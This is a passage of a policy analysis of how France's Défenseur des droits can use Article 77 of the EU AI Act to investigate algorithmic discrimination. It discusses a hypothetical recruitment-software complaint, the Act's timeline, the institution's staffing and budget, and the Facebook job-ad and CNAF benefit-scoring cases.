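She complains to the Défenseur des droits, whose mandate clearly covers age discrimination in recruitment. Under the organic law, its investigators can ask the chain directly for her score, the ranking criteria and the results of other applicants.

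The chain may not know how the tool works, but that would not necessarily protect it. In French civil courts, a claimant alleging discrimination only has to present facts that suggest it. The employer must then show that it had objective reasons for its decision, and the chain would struggle to do so if it could say only that the software gave the claimant a low score.

Suppose the investigators now want the provider's technical file, to see whether the developers checked the tool's results by age. Under the draft, they would send the request to the CNIL, or possibly to the AI Office if the provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. But no French law appears to have made the CNIL the authority for employment, so the route through it lacks a legal basis. The file may also not exist until December 2027, when most of the provider's duties begin.

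If the duties already applied and the CNIL had the role, it would ask the provider for the technical file and the chain for its logs. The AI Act sets no number of days for this. France also has no known procedure for this step, including rules on how the CNIL would send trade secrets or what the Défenseur could do if the CNIL sent only part of the file.

The file might then show that the provider checked for differences between men and women but never for age. The Défenseur could argue that the documentation is insufficient and ask for a test. The CNIL would organise it, perhaps with PEReN's help, by submitting paired applications that differed only in dates that reveal age, such as the year of a diploma. If the older version consistently scored lower, the bookkeeper would have strong evidence. Today this step also lacks a designated authority, and the published draft does not specify who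 would pay for the test or choose its method.

The Défenseur could try a cruder version now, without the CNIL's help, by sending matched applications to the chain. But this would test the whole recruitment process, including any human decisions, so a difference in outcomes would not prove that the software caused it.

The bodies involved could each produce a different result:

| Body | Possible outcome | Available in December 2026? |
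|---|---|---|
| Défenseur des droits | Mediation, recommendations to the chain, or observations in court | Yes |
| Employment tribunal | Compensation for the bookkeeper | Yes |
| CNIL as data protection authority | Orders or fines for unlawful use of personal data | Yes |
| CNIL as market surveillance authority | Correction, withdrawal or recall of the tool | Apparently not, for lack of a designation |
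| DGCCRF | Coordination between authorities, but little direct action because a job applicant is not a consumer | Not under the draft scheme, which Parliament has not approved |

The CNIL's existing role may be the most useful alternative until Parliament acts. If the tool rejected the bookkeeper without meaningful human involvement, the CNIL could investigate under EU data protection rules on automated decisions. CNIL's *Actualité du CEPD* also announces coordinated action by the European Data Protection Board on the use of AI in recruitment. Penalties can be large, and CNIL's *Décisions automatisées* reports a fine of nearly €825 million against Uber over automated decisions.

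Such an investigation would still not be an Article 77 request. The CNIL would decide whether to open it and what to look for, and the Défenseur would have no right under the AI Act to see the file or take part in a test. The bookkeeper would probably do better to pursue the chain through the Défenseur and the employment tribunal, using whatever the chain can be made to disclose. Other applicants would benefit less from a ruling in her favour, because it would bind the chain but not the provider, which could keep selling the same tool to other employers.

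## Staff, expertise and the legal calendar

Article 77 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the main duties for Annex III systems don't start until 2 December 2027, under Article 113 of the amended AI Act as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The 2024 text set the same date for both. The amendment therefore created a sixteen-month gap in which the Défenseur des droits can request documents under Article 77, but companies and administrations don't yet have to draw up most of them.

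| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models, and the confidentiality rules of Article 78 |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 77 and most other parts of the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for new or significantly changed Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

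### What the institution can ask for before December 2027

Providers of recruitment software may have started their technical documentation before the Act requires it. But Article 77 covers documentation created or maintained under the Act, and a provider could argue that this excludes a file it wrote voluntarily.

Some documents should already exist. Developers of general-purpose models have had documentation duties since August 2025, although those with models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. A company that tests a high-risk system in real conditions before launch needs a testing plan, which the Défenseur des droits could request if it needed it for a case. Neither kind of document would help much with a complaint about a tool that an employer has used for years.

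Requests for tests face a similar obstacle, because Article 77 provides only for testing high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk also start in December 2027. The Défenseur could argue that a missing file counts as insufficient and that it may therefore ask for a test, but a provider would probably object that its system is not yet high-risk in law. France has also not designated most of its market surveillance authorities, which adds to the difficulty.

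The high-risk duties will not apply to many systems even after December 2027. If a company put a tool on the market before then, the duties apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so an employer could use an unchanged ranking tool for years without the provider ever having to write the technical documentation. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which is four years into the six-year term of the current Défenseur des droits.

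In the meantime the institution has its ordinary powers of investigation. Whether it can use them on software depends on its staff.

### A small staff with a growing caseload

In 2025, the Défenseur des droits had 262 employees, including 22 in the regions, and 650 volunteer delegates who receive the public in more than 1,000 places. The delegates can only mediate. Employees handle investigations and court submissions, and would also handle Article 77 requests.

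Claire Hédon told deputies at her last annual hearing, in May 2026, that most of those employees are lawyers (Défenseur des droits, *Allocution de la Défenseure des droits*, 2026). The annual report breaks down staff by grade, employment status and sex, but not by speciality, so it doesn't show how many work on algorithms or could understand a model's technical file.

Complaints and requests for information rose 17%, from 140,996 in 2024 to 165,011 in 2025. The Défenseur des droits' *Bilan de mandat* (2026), a review of Hédon's six years in office, forecasts nearly 200,000 in 2026, about twice as many as when she arrived.

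Very little of this work concerns AI. The rights of foreign nationals account for 41% of complaints, and three quarters of those are about renewing a residence permit. Someone whose permit expires while a prefecture fails to answer can lose a job within weeks. Investigating a scoring model may take months and involve no identifiable victim, and it requires staff who could otherwise handle such cases. In 2025 the institution decided only eight times to investigate on its own initiative, across all subjects.

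Parliament voted the Défenseur des droits €30.9 million for 2025, including €22 million for staff. The government then made slightly less available, and the institution had to save about €500,000 on running costs during the year. Its ceiling on posts rose from 256 to 262 full-time equivalents, and it filled three new posts. The budget pages of the annual report mention no post or money for Article 77, but the figures date from before the article applied, and a later budget could have added some.

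Studies and surveys accounted for 5% of running costs, or roughly €420,000. The institution uses this budget to investigate all kinds of discrimination, so a large statistical study of one commercial algorithm would compete with its other research for this money.

The CNIL, which would receive most Article 77 requests under the government's draft plan, is also concerned about its funding. At a hearing recorded by the Assemblée nationale, it told deputies that the AI Act was probably the most significant of the new EU laws adding to its workload, and that it feared it could not fully meet expectations without more resources. A deputy's written question to the government, published on the Assemblée nationale's website, also describes both the CNIL and the Défenseur des droits as underfunded. The Défenseur des droits may therefore have to wait for help from an understaffed authority.

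The institution has done some preparation. In 2025 it took part in talks, led by the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, on how the Article 77 authorities would work with each other and with market surveillance authorities. It also moderates Equinet's AI working group, which has run seminars and a workshop on the legal assessment of AI discrimination cases. Equinet has also published a guide to using the AI Act to investigate bias. The Défenseur des droits has no known Article 77 requests so far, or any known internal procedure for making one.

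### The Facebook job advertisements

The Défenseur des droits's casework is better evidence of what it can do. The 2024 report on automated decisions in public services examined whether officials really took part in those decisions. On 10 October 2025, the institution went further and ruled on the results of a private company's algorithm.

Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads* reports that the campaign group Global Witness and two women's organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, brought the case. The case concerned the system that decides which Facebook users see a job advertisement. Hédon gave deputies two examples from around April 2023. Facebook showed an advertisement for a job in early childhood care to an audience that was 93% women, and one for a job managing IT infrastructure to an audience that was 76% men.

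Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The Défenseur des droits didn't have to show that anyone at Meta, Facebook's owner, intended to exclude women from technical jobs. It relied on the difference in who saw the advertisements and on its finding that the platform had no adequate mechanism for checking its algorithms. HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quotes the decision as finding that the system "constitutes indirect discrimination". Hédon said more cautiously in May 2026 that the situation could amount to indirect discrimination.

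Audience figures like these show a difference between the sexes but not its cause. Women may have clicked more often on childcare advertisements in the past, and the system may have learned from that. The wording or picture may have mattered, or it may have been cheaper to reach one sex than the other. These causes call for different remedies, and Meta could use the uncertainty to dispute both the finding and what it should change.

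Documentation under the AI Act could help narrow down the cause. Annex III lists systems that place targeted job advertisements, so if Facebook's system fits that description, the technical file should cover the data behind it and Meta's checks. A test could then run many advertisements with the same budget and audience settings, changing only the job title in some and only the picture in others. If the audience still split by sex when the picture and wording were neutral, the advertiser's choices would be an unlikely cause.

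Because Facebook is a very large platform, such a request would probably go to the Commission's AI Office, so the missing French designations would matter less. But Facebook's system was in use long before December 2027. Unless Meta significantly changes the system's design after that date, it could argue that the high-risk duties don't apply.

The non-binding decision came two and a half years after the advertisements. Meta rejected it in early November 2025 (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

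### The family benefits score

A second case concerns a public body, the CNAF (Caisse nationale des allocations familiales), France's national family benefits fund, which uses a risk score to choose which households to check. In October 2024, a coalition that includes the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net challenged the score before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. A year later, the Défenseur des droits sent the court its own analysis. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), this analysis confirmed that the score discriminated. However, La Quadrature du Net is a claimant in the case, and the Défenseur des droits publishes such submissions only after the court has ruled.

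*Mémoire en observations* (Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh), the claimants' brief, illustrates the evidence that such a case needs. On 15 January 2026 the CNAF published the code of a new version of the score, including the weight given to each household characteristic, so anyone can now see which characteristics raise the score. The claimants had also asked for the 2018 version, which was in use when they began the case, but the CNAF had not answered when they filed the brief.

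The claimants already had a study by the CNAF's own statisticians, covering both versions and everyone who received family benefits in 2024. It compares the households with the highest 5% of scores with all recipients. Single parents, and single mothers within that group, are over-represented at the top, as are people on the minimum income benefit. The claimants have the study only because some of them, unlike most people who suspect an algorithm of discrimination, sit on the CNAF's AI ethics committee, which received a copy.

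The CNAF disputes that its study is reliable enough to prove discrimination. One weakness is that the top 5% includes more people than the fund checks because of their score. According to the brief, those checked make up about 1.9% of households, based on 254,158 checks in 2021. The claimants reply that a bias in the top 5% is very unlikely to disappear in the top 2%. This is plausible, but they could not measure it directly.

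The CNAF also argues that it needs information on income and family circumstances to calculate benefits. The claimants answer that calculating benefits is different from selecting people for inspection. Their argument is stronger, because a fund may need to know that someone is a single parent without having to treat that as a reason for suspicion.

The harder issue is whether the difference in treatment is necessary. The CNAF says that any score of this kind will by construction select more poor households than well-off ones, and that random checks would shift the burden to other people. To assess that defence, a court would want to know whether a less unequal score would catch almost as many errors. This can't be worked out from the published weights, but it could be tested by running several versions of the score on the same past files, including one that leaves out single parenthood,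 and comparing the errors found and the households selected.

The Défenseur des droits raised the same issue in *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales*, its April 2026 report on welfare fraud checks. The report describes the justification for the differences in treatment as approximate and the evaluation of their effects on users as deficient. It drew on complaints, discussions with the benefit bodies and field observation. The institution's investigators evidently know what to ask about a scoring system, but it is less clear that they could run the comparison themselves.

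The AI Act may not help here for some time. The CNAF could dispute whether its score is a high-risk AI system. Even if it is, the CNAF may have until August 2030 to produce the documentation, because it put the current version into use in January 2026. That would change if it significantly redesigned the score in or after December 2027.

### The EU's standards for equality bodies

EU Directive 2024/1499 and its counterpart for equality between women and men at work, Directive 2024/1500, require each member state to give its equality body the staff, technical means and money it needs to carry out its tasks effectively. Member states had until 19 June 2026 to write both directives into national law.

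France seems to have been late. In its annual report, published in April 2026, the Défenseur des droits said the member states were still transposing the directives. In July, François-Noël Buffet, then the nominee to succeed Hédon, told the Assemblée nationale that transposing EU directives was among the heaviest legal issues facing the institution, and that Hédon had already consulted the Conseil d'État about it. He didn't name the directives, but these two are the most likely, since they concern the institution itself.

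The directives don't set staffing or budget levels, so the government could claim to comply with very little new money. The Commission's monitoring may prove more useful. The Commission has been drawing up indicators to track how states apply the directives, and the Défenseur des droits was one of a few bodies that tested them. If the indicators allow fair comparisons between countries, they could support the institution's complaint that its budget per inhabitant is among the lowest in Europe.

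### From Hédon to Buffet

Hédon repeated that complaint in May 2026, this time linking it to AI. She told deputies that the institution was "largement sous-dotée" (heavily under-resourced) compared with its European counterparts, and that it would have to deal with new EU regulations, notably the AI Act, on top of its added work on whistleblowers. She also said the task for the coming years was to make equality a full requirement in how people design, deploy and supervise digital tools.

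Buffet took over on 23 July 2026, according to a press release from the Défenseur des droits (2026), ten days before Article 77 began to apply. He had given the Assemblée nationale three priorities at his hearing:

- making sure that people can actually exercise the rights they have
- strengthening the institution's role in observing problems and proposing reforms, along with its capacity to act
- maintaining good dialogue with courts, administrations, local authorities and other independent authorities

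None of them is about AI, although the third matters for Article 77 because the Défenseur des droits now depends on other authorities for access to files. When a deputy asked how he would deal with the growing number of complaints, Buffet said AI could support the delegates' work. The institution had already bought equipment for an internal AI system, due in 2026, to help staff and delegates search its documents. The system may save time, but it won't give them the skills to audit a recruitment tool.

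The Socialist deputy Marietta Karamanli said she was surprised that Buffet had taken no position on the institution's resources, and asked whether he would defend a protected budget. Buffet answered that he had not yet seen the accounts and wanted first to examine how quickly the institution could handle complaints. He added that it would probably be necessary to fight for the staff and equipment it needed. If he does, he will find it easier to justify funding for the backlog of complaints, which ministers can count, than for Article 77 work, whose cost is hard to estimate before anyone has made a request.
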